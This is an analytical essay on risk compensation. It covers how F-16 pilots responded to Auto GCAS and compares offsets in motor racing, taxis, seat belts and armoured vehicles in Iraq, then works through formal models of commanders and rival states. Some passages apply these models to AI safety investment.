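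Test pilots argued about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Those in developmental testing, which checks that a system works as designed, typically wanted them off because they worried that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close they could get to the ground. Those in operational testing, which checks how a system performs in realistic missions, typically wanted them on. The chevrons warn the pilot that a violent manoeuvre is coming and give the pilot a chance to pull up first.

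The developmental testers had a good point, and the chevrons may well affect flying more than the automatic pull-up does. Lyons and colleagues explain that pilots normally add a safety buffer that grows with their uncertainty, for example in turbulence or poor visibility. The chevrons remove some of this uncertainty by showing how much time is left, so pilots can safely use more of that time.

Suppose that in the 30-degree dive described earlier, a cautious pilot pulls up with 2.5 seconds to spare, and that the chevrons then make the pilot confident enough to wait until 2 seconds are left. The aircraft gets 125 metres closer to the target and about 60 metres lower. Koltai and colleagues report that the automatic pull-up begins with 1.5 seconds left, and the programme's manager, Amy Burns, put it even later, so Auto GCAS never takes over. The pilot has given up a fifth of the safety margin,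 but a count of automatic recoveries would not show the change.

Koltai and colleagues proposed an experiment to settle the dispute. Pilots would fly a simulator with Auto GCAS, some with the chevrons and some without, and the researchers would compare how low each group flew. They would also record the pilots' trust in the system, sense of risk, confidence at low altitude and attitudes to safety. In the other version of the paper, they would compare each pilot's height with a baseline, which would help to separate the effect of the chevrons from differences in how bold the pilots are.

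This would be a useful experiment, but both groups would have Auto GCAS, so it would test only the display. It would need a third group without Auto GCAS to show whether the protection itself makes pilots bolder. Pilots might also fly low in every group because a simulator crash can't kill them.

### What happened in the squadrons

After the first F-16s received Auto GCAS, the US Air Force paid for a study of the pilots who used it. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* announced a four-year project to document the pilots' experience and concerns and the technology's benefits. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported the first year's results. The researchers interviewed pilots about how their opinions had developed, how well they understood the system and whether it had affected their behaviour.

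The pilots generally trusted the system about as much as they should and stayed sceptical of it. But Ho and colleagues also found that the cue that lets a pilot anticipate a recovery had "the potential to change operational flight behavior". They described this as unanticipated, although the test pilots had been arguing about it before the system entered service. The finding makes the test pilots' worry more credible because it came from people who flew ordinary missions and had not helped to build the system. However, it concerns only a possible change in behaviour, and interviews cannot show how low anyone flew.

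The pilots also said that triggering Auto GCAS did not damage a pilot's reputation. This suggests that fear of embarrassment does less than one might expect to keep pilots well away from the point where the software takes over.

Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarised three years of surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots, carried out between 2015 and 2018.

| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust in Auto GCAS | Activation rate |
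|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Very uneven, moderate at best | about 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | about 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | about 34% |

In the first year the system made errors, pilots knew little about it, and some units flew with it switched off. Trust grew mainly because of the saves, especially after pilots saw the video of the unconscious student's recovery. Pilots also practised with a related feature, the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which performs a recovery on request. This let them get used to the manoeuvre without nearly hitting the ground.

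By the third year, the chevrons were "incorporated into Strafe training & ops". This is the clearest sign that pilots were using part of a safety system in attacks, but it doesn't show that their attacks became riskier. Strafing had caused many of the early complaints about unwanted recoveries, so instructors may have taught pilots to watch the chevrons and break off before the software did it for them. That could make attacks more disciplined, or it could teach pilots to press every attack until the chevrons had almost met. Lyons does not report which happened.

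The rising activation rate is weak evidence that pilots fly more aggressively. It appears to be the share of pilots who had ever experienced an automatic recovery, and that share would grow with time even if nobody flew differently. If each pilot had a 10% chance of a first activation every year, the share would be 10% after one year, 19% after two and 27% after three. The reported 34% is higher, but with only about 100 pilots the difference could easily be due to chance. More pilots were also complaining about unwanted recoveries by the second year, and those recoveries would raise the rate even if pilots flew no more aggressively.

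Pilots came to trust Auto GCAS more over time. In the earlier study, 11 test pilots graphed how their trust had changed compared with what they thought the system could do. They began by trusting it too little and still trusted it slightly too little at the end, which Koltai and colleagues attributed partly to the scepticism that pilots learn at test pilot school. Ordinary pilots, who have not had that training, started with less trust than the researchers might have hoped, but three years later almost all of those surveyed trusted the system. The number surveyed had nearly halved by then, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply, but this probably doesn't explain such a large change.

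A pilot's experience may also matter. *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots*, a 2017 paper by members of the same research team, found that novice and experienced F-16 pilots trusted the system about equally, but novices reported on a questionnaire a greater potential for complacency. That complacency may mean paying less attention to the ground, which is dangerous but not aggressive and gives a pilot no advantage in combat. Still, if Auto GCAS does make some pilots bolder, the least experienced are the obvious ones to watch.

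*Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (2017) used survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots to study how their use of Auto GCAS related to how useful and easy to use they found it. This helps explain why pilots accept the system, but not how they fly with it.

### Minimum heights and supervision

Pilots who feel safer cannot decide on their own to fly lower in training. The U.S. Air Force's *F-16—Operations Procedures* (2026) sets a minimum height of 1,000 feet for low-level flying. Pilots may go lower only under an approved training programme that takes them down in steps, and they must climb back to at least 1,000 feet if they become overloaded or distracted. They must also keep Auto GCAS on for every flight unless a fault makes it unsafe, so units can no longer leave it off, as some did in the first year.

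The same rules make careless flying hard to hide. Pilots record video as much as they can, and flight leads debrief every mission and review the video of all its tactical parts. The stated purpose of the review is to check how well pilots tense their muscles to stay conscious in hard turns, but a flight lead might also notice a dangerously low pull-up.

The Air Force does not seem to have relaxed its height limits recently. The 2026 manual replaced one from February 2020, and its summary of changes does not mention low-altitude flying. The rules for briefing pilots on Auto GCAS are also nearly identical to those in a version the U.S. Air Force (2023) issued for its 35th Fighter Wing. If growing trust in the system had led commanders to lower the limits, the change might appear in these documents. But Auto GCAS had been in service for more than five years by 2020, so this comparison would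 miss any earlier change. The rules are also largely for training, and a wartime commander could ask for a waiver.

Each wing must say whether any kinds of flying, such as bad-weather flights, night flights, low-altitude training and high-g sorties, require a fully working Auto GCAS. This provision could lead to more caution or more risk-taking. If the wing already allowed such flights without the system, the requirement adds caution. But if a commander approves a dangerous night mission only because Auto GCAS will be on, the command is offsetting some of the added safety by taking more risk, even though every pilot obeys the rules.

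### Why many pilots may not have changed

Fighter pilots tend to think that crashes happen to other people. Nearly every test pilot whom Koltai and colleagues interviewed mentioned a colleague who had died by flying into the ground, yet they described Auto GCAS as good for the pilot community rather than something they needed themselves. One remarked that "a pilot does not go out thinking he is going to crash". People can only compensate for a risk they notice, so a pilot who already thinks the danger is close to zero will not feel much safer with Auto GCAS and has little reason to fly differently.

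This seems a better argument against a large effect than pilots' scepticism about the technology, which has faded. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes their early "fierce resistance" to the system despite the lives it could save. A few years and several saves were enough to overcome it.

Waiting for the automatic recovery is also a poor tactic, because the pilot gives up control over the end of the attack and depends on the terrain map. The U.S. Air Force cautions that without the right map data, the system protects the aircraft only down to 50 feet above sea level. A pilot who relied on Auto GCAS over a badly mapped enemy country could therefore hit higher ground and die.

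These points apply to pilots who intend to let the software pull up. They matter much less for pilots who use the chevrons to pull up by hand a fraction of a second later. Most likely, some pilots now break off attacks a little later, but very few rely on the software to save them. This is a guess based on interviews and how the system works.

### Why crash figures cannot settle it

The accident record since 2014 doesn't settle whether pilots fly more aggressively with Auto GCAS. Even if they had become much bolder, a very effective device could have prevented most of the resulting ground collisions.

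Suppose a fleet would have ten crashes into terrain over some period without Auto GCAS, and that the system prevents 98% of them, as its developers estimated from past accidents. If pilots fly as before, the expected number of crashes falls to 0.2. If they fly more boldly and get into danger twice as often, the expected number is 0.4, a difference nobody could detect in a real fleet. The added risk-taking would offset only about 2% of the system's benefit. Pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often to cancel all of it.

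Bolder flying could also create situations that the system handles less well, and then the 98% would be too high. But a low offset should not reassure an opponent. It measures how much safety a force has lost, while an opponent cares about how much closer the aircraft can now come. In this example, the device is so good that pilots could fly far more aggressively and still crash much less than before.

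Reports of automatic recoveries have a different weakness, because they miss a pilot who regularly pulls up half a second later than before but never triggers a recovery. When Auto GCAS probably prevents a crash, or an unwanted recovery seriously disrupts a mission, the unit must save the head-up display video from one minute before the event to 30 seconds after it, along with the flight recorder data. These records would help investigators judge whether the pilot had been relying on the system.

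The best evidence would come from ordinary flights. The Air Force fitted Auto GCAS to its newer F-16s first, so for a time pilots flew similar missions with and without it. Researchers could compare the two groups' recorded heights and dive angles, allowing for pilot experience and mission type, and check whether the difference changed when the older jets were converted. They could also check whether pilots with the chevrons switched on broke off their attacks later. None of the trust studies made these comparisons.

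## What happened when other protective equipment was introduced in war, sport and transport?

Researchers have studied racing drivers, taxi drivers, motorists and American soldiers in Iraq using the kind of comparison that is missing for Auto GCAS. The share of the safety benefit offset by riskier behaviour ranged from roughly zero to roughly 100%.

### Racing drivers

Motor racing resembles air combat more than ordinary driving does, because drivers compete near the limits of their cars and gain directly from going faster. It is also easier to study. The economist Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that racing let him see how the same drivers responded to safer cars on the same tracks and in the same weather. Organisers require the safety equipment, so the results do not depend on which drivers choose to buy it.

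Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) examines NASCAR, the leading American stock-car series. It used race and accident records from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, but total injuries still fell, according to a passage quoted in Microeconomics and Behaviour's *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010). The riskier driving therefore offset some, but not all, of the safety benefit.

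Andrew Maness later analysed 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013. According to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), his main result was that recklessness rises by up to 3.8% when driver safety improves by 10%. If this means that each crash is 10% less likely to injure the driver and that there are 3.8% more crashes, injuries fall to 0.90 × 1.038 = 0.934 of their old level. That is a drop of 6.6% instead of 10%, so the extra crashes offset about a third of the safety gain.

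More generally, if a device cuts the harm per accident by a share e, and bolder behaviour raises the number of accidents by a share a, then

offset = a × (1 − e) / e

As with Auto GCAS, riskier behavior offsets little of the user's benefit if the device is effective enough. In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied the head-and-neck restraint, which keeps a racing driver's head from whipping forward in a crash. Econlib quotes their finding that the compulsory restraint "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" while accidents per race increased. If the restraint prevented 95% of serious injuries and crashes rose by 20%, the extra crashes would offset only about 1% of the benefit to drivers.

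The restraint does not protect people outside the car, however, so additional crashes only increase their risk. Pope and Tollison also found a greater risk to spectators and to pit crews, the mechanics who service the cars during a race. A device can therefore protect its user with almost no offset and still make shared accidents more common. A study that counted only injured drivers would have missed the harm to others.

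The restraint's share of the rise in accidents is less certain. NASCAR's rule covered every driver, so the same races had no unprotected drivers for comparison, and cars and tracks were changing too. Maness attributes only a 3.6% rise in wrecked cars to the restraint, energy-absorbing track walls and a redesigned car combined. If that is right, drivers responded only slightly to the added safety.

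Formula One drivers seem to have responded more strongly. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset of 100%. The study covers only one decade of a small sport, so the exact figure deserves little weight. It also found a larger response when it looked only at changes in a driver's chance of dying once an accident had happened, which suggests that drivers adjust even to equipment that helps them only after a crash.

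### Taxi drivers with antilock brakes

Antilock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports a trial in Munich that tested Wilde's theory that people cancel out every such safety gain by taking more risks. The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes, so reckless drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

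Wilde reports in *Target Risk* that the company's taxis had 747 accidents, and that the taxis with antilock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate than those without, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is often taken to mean that riskier driving cancelled about 100% of the brakes' safety benefit. That follows only if the brakes would have prevented a good number of accidents had nobody changed their driving, and many collisions in slow city traffic have nothing to do with locked wheels.

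The drivers' behavior is better evidence of compensation. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers used up the added safety, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes could do in certain conditions. Neither makes a trip faster, so some of the safety was lost without any gain in performance.

A separate study of taxis, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, found that drivers with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely. They drove no faster, perhaps because the traffic was too dense for them to choose their speed. The study cites the shorter gaps as support for the idea that people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that reduce injuries. That idea makes sense for taxi drivers, who can feel their brakes working every day and may never see an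 airbag inflate. It fits racing drivers poorly, since they responded to a neck restraint, which only reduces injuries. They probably did so because they expect to crash and therefore think about protection in a crash.

Ordinary motorists may not drive differently even with better brakes. In an experiment for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, people drove instrumented cars for one month with antilock brakes and one month without. No measure of how they drove differed significantly between the two types of brake. A month may be too short for habits to change. Private motorists also seldom brake hard enough to notice the antilock system, and unlike taxi drivers, they do not earn more by fitting in another trip.

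### Seat belts

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant evidence of risk compensation among drivers. They used data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. New York passed the first American seat-belt law in December 1984, and almost every other state followed at different dates, so Cohen and Einav could compare states with and without a law in the same year.

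Cohen and Einav, like Peltzman, looked at deaths among people outside cars. A driver's belt cannot protect a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, so if belts make drivers bolder, more of these people should die. They found that wearing belts significantly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

Some earlier studies had linked seat belt use to more deaths. Cohen and Einav thought these studies had reversed cause and effect, because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous. They therefore used the new seat belt laws to isolate increases in belt use not caused by more dangerous roads. With this method, the apparent harm to people outside cars was no longer significant.

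Belts saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government's figure was 5,536. The shortfall is 46% to 73% of the government's figure, but without additional deaths outside cars there is little reason to attribute it to bolder driving. The government may have been too optimistic. Deaths outside cars don't reveal all bolder driving, however, because a belted driver who takes an empty country bend too fast endangers only the people in the car.

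Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, and in most versions of the analysis deaths outside cars did not rise. But when the researchers gave more populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose in three of four versions after states tightened an existing law. Extra deaths outside cars may therefore have offset a small part of the lives saved inside them, but a full offset does not fit the data.

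The offset varies widely across these studies. It is near zero for seat belts, probably a third or less for stock-car drivers, and may have been complete for the Munich taxis and early Formula One. For a new device about which nothing else is known, the best guess is well below half.

### Parachutes and timid pilots

In the First World War, Britain gave parachutes to balloon observers but not to aeroplane pilots, who flew without them until the armistice. Germany began issuing them to pilots in 1918. The usual explanation for Britain's policy is that officials feared parachutes would weaken pilots' fighting spirit and tempt them to abandon aircraft that could still get home.

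Popular histories often attribute to the Air Board, which oversaw British military aviation, a sentence saying that parachutes would weaken pilots' fighting spirit, but they seldom cite an original document. There were also practical objections. Early parachutes were heavy and bulky, and some opened with a line attached to the aircraft, which could snag if the aircraft was spinning. The worry about fighting spirit may have been real, but it may not have decided the matter.

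The worry was the reverse of risk compensation as this literature usually describes it. Auto GCAS makes it safer to continue an attack, while a parachute makes it safer to give up. A pilot with a parachute might take on more dangerous fights because he could survive losing one, or he might bail out earlier. Safety equipment may therefore make a force more or less aggressive, depending partly on whether it protects people who keep fighting or those who stop.

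### Armoured vehicles in Iraq

The best military data come from the US Army in Iraq, which twice replaced the wheeled vehicles its troops used every day. According to slides by Rohlfs and Sullivan (2010), *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, the Army exchanged light vehicles for medium-armoured ones between late 2005 and early 2008, and began to replace those with heavily armoured ones in late 2007. The three types cost about $50,000, $170,000 and $600,000 each. According to Breaking Defense (2012), the medium type was the factory-armoured Humvee and the heavy type was the MRAP, a vehicle built to withstand mines and roadside bombs.

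A Pentagon official had said that troops in an MRAP were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in a Humvee. This is an engineering estimate in Evans's sense because it assumes that the same explosions would happen whichever vehicle the troops were in. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011) instead counted all soldiers' deaths in each unit, inside vehicles or out. They followed 424 units over 71 months and compared units that received the new vehicles at different times, adjusting for the violence in each province each month.

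The table shows how monthly deaths changed for every 100 light vehicles that a unit replaced. The ranges cover seven versions of the analysis.

| Type of unit | Medium armour | Heavy armour | Change in driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | −0.04 to −0.43 | −0.05 to −0.31 | No consistent change |
| Armoured and cavalry | −0.03 to +0.21 | −0.06 to +0.31 | Less use of tanks and other tracked vehicles |
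| Administrative and support | 0.00 to +0.12 | −0.02 to +0.08 | Less use of heavy-armoured vehicles, but imprecise |
| Artillery, engineers, military police and others | −0.02 to −0.28 | −0.01 to −0.31 | Much more use of wheeled vehicles |

Medium armour reduced infantry deaths. The two most favourable estimates average about 0.4 fewer deaths a month per 100 vehicles, or about 14 lives saved over the vehicles' assumed three-year life. This matches the claim of one life saved for every seven vehicles, which Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* quotes from an essay by Rohlfs and Sullivan. Heavy armour saved almost no more lives than medium armour. The office in charge of the MRAP disputed Rohlfs and Sullivan's data, and most of the individual estimates are imprecise.

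Kniesner, Leeth and Sullivan (2013), in *Evaluating the Tradeoffs Between Dollars Spent and Lives Saved in Military Settings*, attributed the small effect of so much added armour to either bolder behaviour by the troops or a reaction by the enemy, and did not separate the two. Insurgents who saw that bombs no longer destroyed vehicles may have started attacking soldiers on foot instead. In a count of deaths, this would look the same as risk compensation, even if American soldiers had not changed their behaviour. Road safety has no equivalent, because drivers do not face an enemy who adapts to their seat belts.

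Timing explains this at least as well, because the heavy vehicles arrived when the war had become much calmer. The average heavy vehicle was in a unit that had casualties on 0.1 days a month, compared with 0.44 for the average medium vehicle, so there were few deaths left to prevent. Rohlfs and Sullivan roughly estimated that heavy armour would have been well worth its cost in a more violent period.

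Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), replying to a critic, Franz Gayl, in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, wrote only that safer vehicles "may have increased their willingness to take on risks". Gayl wanted to compare deaths per attack. Rohlfs and Sullivan answered, correctly, that this would miss any effect of the vehicles on where and how often attacks happened. But their own method measures all these effects together, so it cannot show which occurred.

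The mileage records are a better guide to whether troops did riskier work. In artillery, engineer and military police units, replacing a light vehicle with a medium one added 344 to 989 miles a month to the unit's driving, and replacing one with a heavy vehicle added 602 to 690. These are very large increases, since the average vehicle drove only 467 miles a month. Deaths in these units do not appear to have risen with the extra driving, a result that commanders would want from better armour and that would worry their enemies.

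The extra miles do not necessarily mean that soldiers became bolder. By the later part of the period, troops used the remaining light vehicles only on bases, so some of the extra driving may reflect Army rules about which vehicles could go out rather than soldiers' own choices. The records also do not show whether the additional trips were more dangerous than the old ones.

When tank and cavalry units received better wheeled vehicles, they drove their tanks and other tracked vehicles less. This probably helped the insurgents, because the units gave up both protection and firepower. Rohlfs and Sullivan suggest that it may explain why deaths in these units seemed to rise. The two researchers had also heard of soldiers avoiding dirt roads and bridges because the new vehicles were so heavy. Protection can therefore give forces more freedom to operate but also restrict them if it adds weight,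 which software such as Auto GCAS does not.

### Managers, commanders and backups

A racing driver decides how fast to take a corner, but in a shipping line or an army, someone else usually sets the schedule. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices often allow managers to run a system faster or in worse weather. One of his examples was marine radar, which lets a ship keep moving in fog that would otherwise force it to slow down or stop. An owner who loses money on late cargo will expect the ship to keep moving. Ships have collided even though each had the other on its radar, because the crews misread what the other ship was about to do.

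Perrow worked from accident reports and case histories, so he could not calculate an offset. His shipping example also mixes risk compensation with moral hazard, since the owner who wants the ship to hurry is not aboard. The same is true of a general who orders more missions because the vehicles are safer. More cautious crews would not solve this problem, because they do not choose the pace.

David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people work with complex machines, argue more broadly in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2006) that every system operates at the limit of its capacity, and that people will use any improvement to reach a new intensity and tempo of activity. They call this the "law of stretched systems" and credit it to Larry Hirschhorn. As evidence they cite a study of the 1991 Gulf War by the military analysts Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner. Much of the equipment in the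 American, other Western and Saudi forces was meant to reduce fatigue and make the operator's job easier. According to Cordesman and Wagner, commanders used it to get their people to do more, faster and in more complicated ways.

This historical evidence bears most directly on tempo, but it is the judgement of two analysts, not a measured comparison. It mostly concerns equipment that saves effort, which only partly overlaps with equipment that prevents accidents. A short, intense war would also have worked crews hard whatever equipment they used. "Law" is too strong a word, since antilock brakes did not change how the American motorists drove. The claim is more convincing for armies at war, where a commander who leaves capacity unused may lose to one who uses it.

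Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, applied a similar argument to backups in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He gave three reasons why adding a backup can make a system less safe. One fault can disable several parts at once, people may neglect a task because they assume someone else is doing it, and an organisation that feels protected may push the system harder. His example of the third was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after a launch in unusually cold weather in 1986. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in its booster rockets, and managers were more willing to launch because they believed the second would hold if the first failed.

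Suppose, using invented numbers, that a seal fails once in 100 launches. With a second, independent seal, both would fail together only once in 10,000 launches. Managers then feel able to launch in cold that makes each seal fail one time in ten. Both now fail once in 100 launches, the same rate as a single seal in warm weather, so the riskier launches have offset 100% of the second seal's benefit. If the cold stiffens both seals together, the backup is least likely to work in the conditions where managers rely on it. The failures are then no longer independent, and the joint could fail as often as one launch in ten.

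### When offsets were large

The large offsets came where people could see or feel that they were safer, gained something from acting more boldly, and were free to do so. Munich's taxi drivers felt their brakes working, had fares to earn and chose how closely to follow the car in front. Reward seems especially important. Motorists also know they are wearing a seat belt and can drive faster, but most gain only a few minutes by doing so, and their offset was close to zero.

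It is harder to judge how free people are to change their behaviour in an armed force, because the commander may decide this rather than the person the equipment protects. Peacetime training rules leave F-16 pilots little freedom to fly lower, for example, but in a war commanders could relax those rules just when flying low would be most useful. The cases in this section also differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each condition contributed.

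## When do formal models predict that a safety gain will be spent on performance?

Formal models specify how the reward for acting boldly affects the offset. They calculate how someone who weighs this reward against the chance of an accident would respond if accidents became less likely. The models can show which features of a situation make the offset large, but they cannot predict its size for a real aircraft or AI system because most of their numbers are invented.

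### One commander

The simplest model has a single decision-maker. *notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies it to a laboratory choosing how capable an AI system to deploy, but the same algebra fits a commander choosing how aggressively to use a force. Call the aggressiveness a and the level of safety S. The chance of avoiding a disastrous accident is

e^(−a/S)

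It is 100% for a commander who does nothing and falls as aggressiveness rises, more slowly when S is high. An accident is worth zero to the commander. Avoiding one is worth a + k, where k is the value of holding back completely and keeping the force intact. The commander therefore picks a to maximise

e^(−a/S) × (a + k)

A small increase in aggressiveness raises the value of surviving in proportion to 1/(a + k) and cuts the chance of surviving in proportion to 1/S. The increase is worthwhile until these are equal, which happens when a + k = S. The best choice is therefore

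a = S − k

or zero if S is smaller than k.

With k = 2 and S = 4, the commander chooses an aggressiveness of 2 and survives with a probability of 61%. Engineers then double S to 8. Survival would rise to 78% if aggressiveness stayed at 2, but the commander raises it to 6, and survival falls to 47%. In road-safety terms, the offset is 178%.

The commander is better off despite surviving less often, because surviving is now worth 8 instead of 4, which raises the expected payoff from 2.4 to 3.8.

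The result changes if aggressiveness has a ceiling. An aircraft can fly only so low and a crew can fly only so many sorties, so beyond some point more boldness gains nothing. With a ceiling of 3, the same doubling of S raises survival from 61% to 69%. Bolder behavior offsets 53% of the safety gain, and the expected payoff still rises, to 3.4.

| Safety level S | Aggressiveness, no ceiling | Survival | Aggressiveness, ceiling of 3 | Survival |
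|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 61% | 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 3 | 55% | 3 | 55% |
| 8 | 6 | 47% | 3 | 69% |
| 20 | 18 | 41% | 3 | 86% |

Compensation is large where more aggressiveness still improves performance, and small near a ceiling, where it adds little. With a ceiling, survival first falls as safety improves and then recovers. The essay's example is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once aeroplanes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, since an airline gains little from flying recklessly. A racing driver, by contrast, can often improve the odds of winning by going slightly faster. The essay suggests that this difference largely explains why compensation seems stronger in racing than in ordinary driving, and in driving than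 in flying.

### The value of holding back

The direction of the effect depends on k. If k is zero, meaning that holding back is no better than having the accident, the commander always sets a equal to S. The chance of survival is then 37% however safe the equipment is. Wilde also predicted a constant accident rate, which he attributed to a psychological thermostat. Here it follows just from the commander maximising a payoff of a particular shape.

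If k is negative, doing nothing is worse than an accident, as it might be for a garrison that expects the enemy to overrun it. With k = −2, raising S from 4 to 8 raises aggressiveness from 6 to 10, but survival also improves, from 22% to 29%. A desperate force uses only part of a safety gain to take more risk because its risks are already so large, while a comfortable force has been holding back and has more restraint to give up.

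The essay concludes that people can typically be expected to more than offset a safety gain when they prefer holding back to having an accident and current use is far below what they would choose if safety were no concern. The second condition is demanding, and one commenter objected that AI developers were not holding back much, in which case safety work makes their systems safer. The author largely agreed about the present but expected restraint, and therefore compensation, to grow as systems became more dangerous. Armed forces clearly do hold back in peacetime. The US Air Force, for example, sets minimum heights for low flying.

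### Safeguards that protect only moderate use

In this model, doubling S lets the commander be twice as aggressive at the same risk. Because greater safety lowers the risk of any given level of aggressiveness, it tends to encourage the commander to be more aggressive. But some safety measures do not work this way.

Suppose engineers offer the original commander, who has S = 4 and an aggressiveness of 2, a safeguard that doubles S only for aggressiveness up to 2, such as a monitor that works in clear weather against a short list of targets and shuts down otherwise. If the commander keeps aggressiveness at 2, the chance of survival is now 78% and the expected payoff is 3.1. Being more aggressive would mean losing the protection, for a payoff of at most 2.4. The commander therefore doesn't become more aggressive, and the offset is zero.

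This result is more useful for designing safeguards than the formula for a. Two devices that protect today's operations equally well can have very different effects on future operations, depending on how well they would work in operations that are now too dangerous to attempt. The essay therefore recommends making moderately capable systems safer, but not the highly capable ones that go unused for fear of accidents. It adds that this is only one consideration, since there are other reasons to work on the most capable systems.

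Compensation also takes time, because commanders have to rewrite rules and train people. Until they do, the full safety gain remains. A safeguard introduced shortly before a crisis may therefore reduce accidents during that crisis, even if compensation would eventually cancel the gain.

The recipient of a safeguard can also respond by doing less safety work of its own, which economists call crowding out. This can cancel the safeguard's benefit even when nobody acts more boldly. For example, a navy that receives a rival's testing software might close its own testing office.

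### When people misjudge the safety gain

The commander in these examples knows exactly how safe the equipment is. Real commanders have to guess, and misjudging the size of an improvement can matter more than the improvement itself.

If S rises from 4 to 8 but the commander does not notice, aggressiveness stays at 2 and survival rises to 78%. If S instead rises only from 4 to 5 but a salesman convinces the commander that it has reached 8, the commander chooses an aggressiveness of 6, and survival falls from 61% to 30%. The true expected payoff is also slightly lower than before the equipment arrived, so in this case the commander has made a mistake.

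A steady bias does less to change the direction of the effect. A commander who always believes S is twice its true value is too aggressive at every level of safety, but still responds to an improvement in the same direction as a well-informed commander. Exaggerating an improvement is more dangerous, which is a reason to tell users what a safeguard cannot do rather than promote it as a combat improvement.

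### Two states in a race

A lone commander who judges safer equipment correctly is never worse off for having it, but two rivals who do so can be. Stafford and colleagues model states competing over a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state can use the technology early or wait until it has learned how to reduce the danger, and a state that starts behind may catch up. A state can also cut corners, accepting a greater risk of disaster for a better chance of winning. They find that when the competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse efforts to make those technologies safer.

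A one-round example with invented numbers shows why. Two equally capable states each choose a cautious or a bold version of a weapon. If both choose the same version, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one chooses the bold version, that state wins 75% of the time. The cautious version never causes a disaster, but each bold version in use causes one with probability d. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 100. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 30 if the two are moderately hostile and by 60 if they are bitter enemies.

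Take the moderately hostile pair. If both are cautious, each loses half the time, at an expected cost of 15. A state that switches to the bold version loses only a quarter of the time but may cause a disaster, so its expected cost is

100d + (1 − d) × 7.5

This is below 15 only if d is less than about 8%. For the bitter enemies, the threshold is about 18%. The table shows the total chance of a disaster once both states have made their best choice.

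| Accident risk of each bold version | Total risk, moderate hostility | Total risk, bitter hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 0% | 28% |
| 10% | 0% | 19% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% | 2% |

Among the moderately hostile states, cutting the bold version's accident risk from 10% to 5% raises the total risk from zero to 10%, because both states now consider that version safe enough to choose. Each state's expected loss also rises, from 15 to 23, because both have become bolder, so neither gains an advantage and both now face a possible disaster. Neither can reduce its expected loss by returning to the cautious version alone.

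Bitter enemies reach the turning point at a lower level of safety. Losing is so costly to them that they adopt the bold version while it is still very dangerous. After that they can't become any bolder, so any further safety improvement reduces the total risk. Cutting the weapon's risk from 15% to 10% therefore helps them, while the moderately hostile pair would still not use it.

The bitter enemies still face at least as much danger as the moderately hostile states at every level of accident risk in the table. Hostility only makes a further safety gain more likely to help, for much the same reason that a low k did for the lone commander.

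Stafford and colleagues also find that being behind can make a state more or less likely to use a risky technology, depending on how hostile it is. A moderately hostile state that is behind does not use the technology unless it catches up. A bitterly hostile state that is fairly close to the leader will use it because the dangerous version offers its best chance of winning, so the shared risk falls if that state draws level. Technical help that narrows the gap could therefore cause or prevent reckless use, apart from any safety it adds.

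### Giving the safeguard to only one side

In the table, both states receive the same improvement, as they would if researchers published a safety technique. Giving a technique to a rival, however, may improve only the rival's weapon.

In the earlier example of moderately hostile states, neither uses the bold version when its accident risk is 10%. Suppose one state gives the other a safeguard that cuts this risk to 5%. The recipient switches to the bold version, and its expected loss falls from 15 to 12. The donor's best response is to remain cautious, but its expected loss rises from 15 to 26 because it loses the race more often and faces a new 5% risk of disaster.

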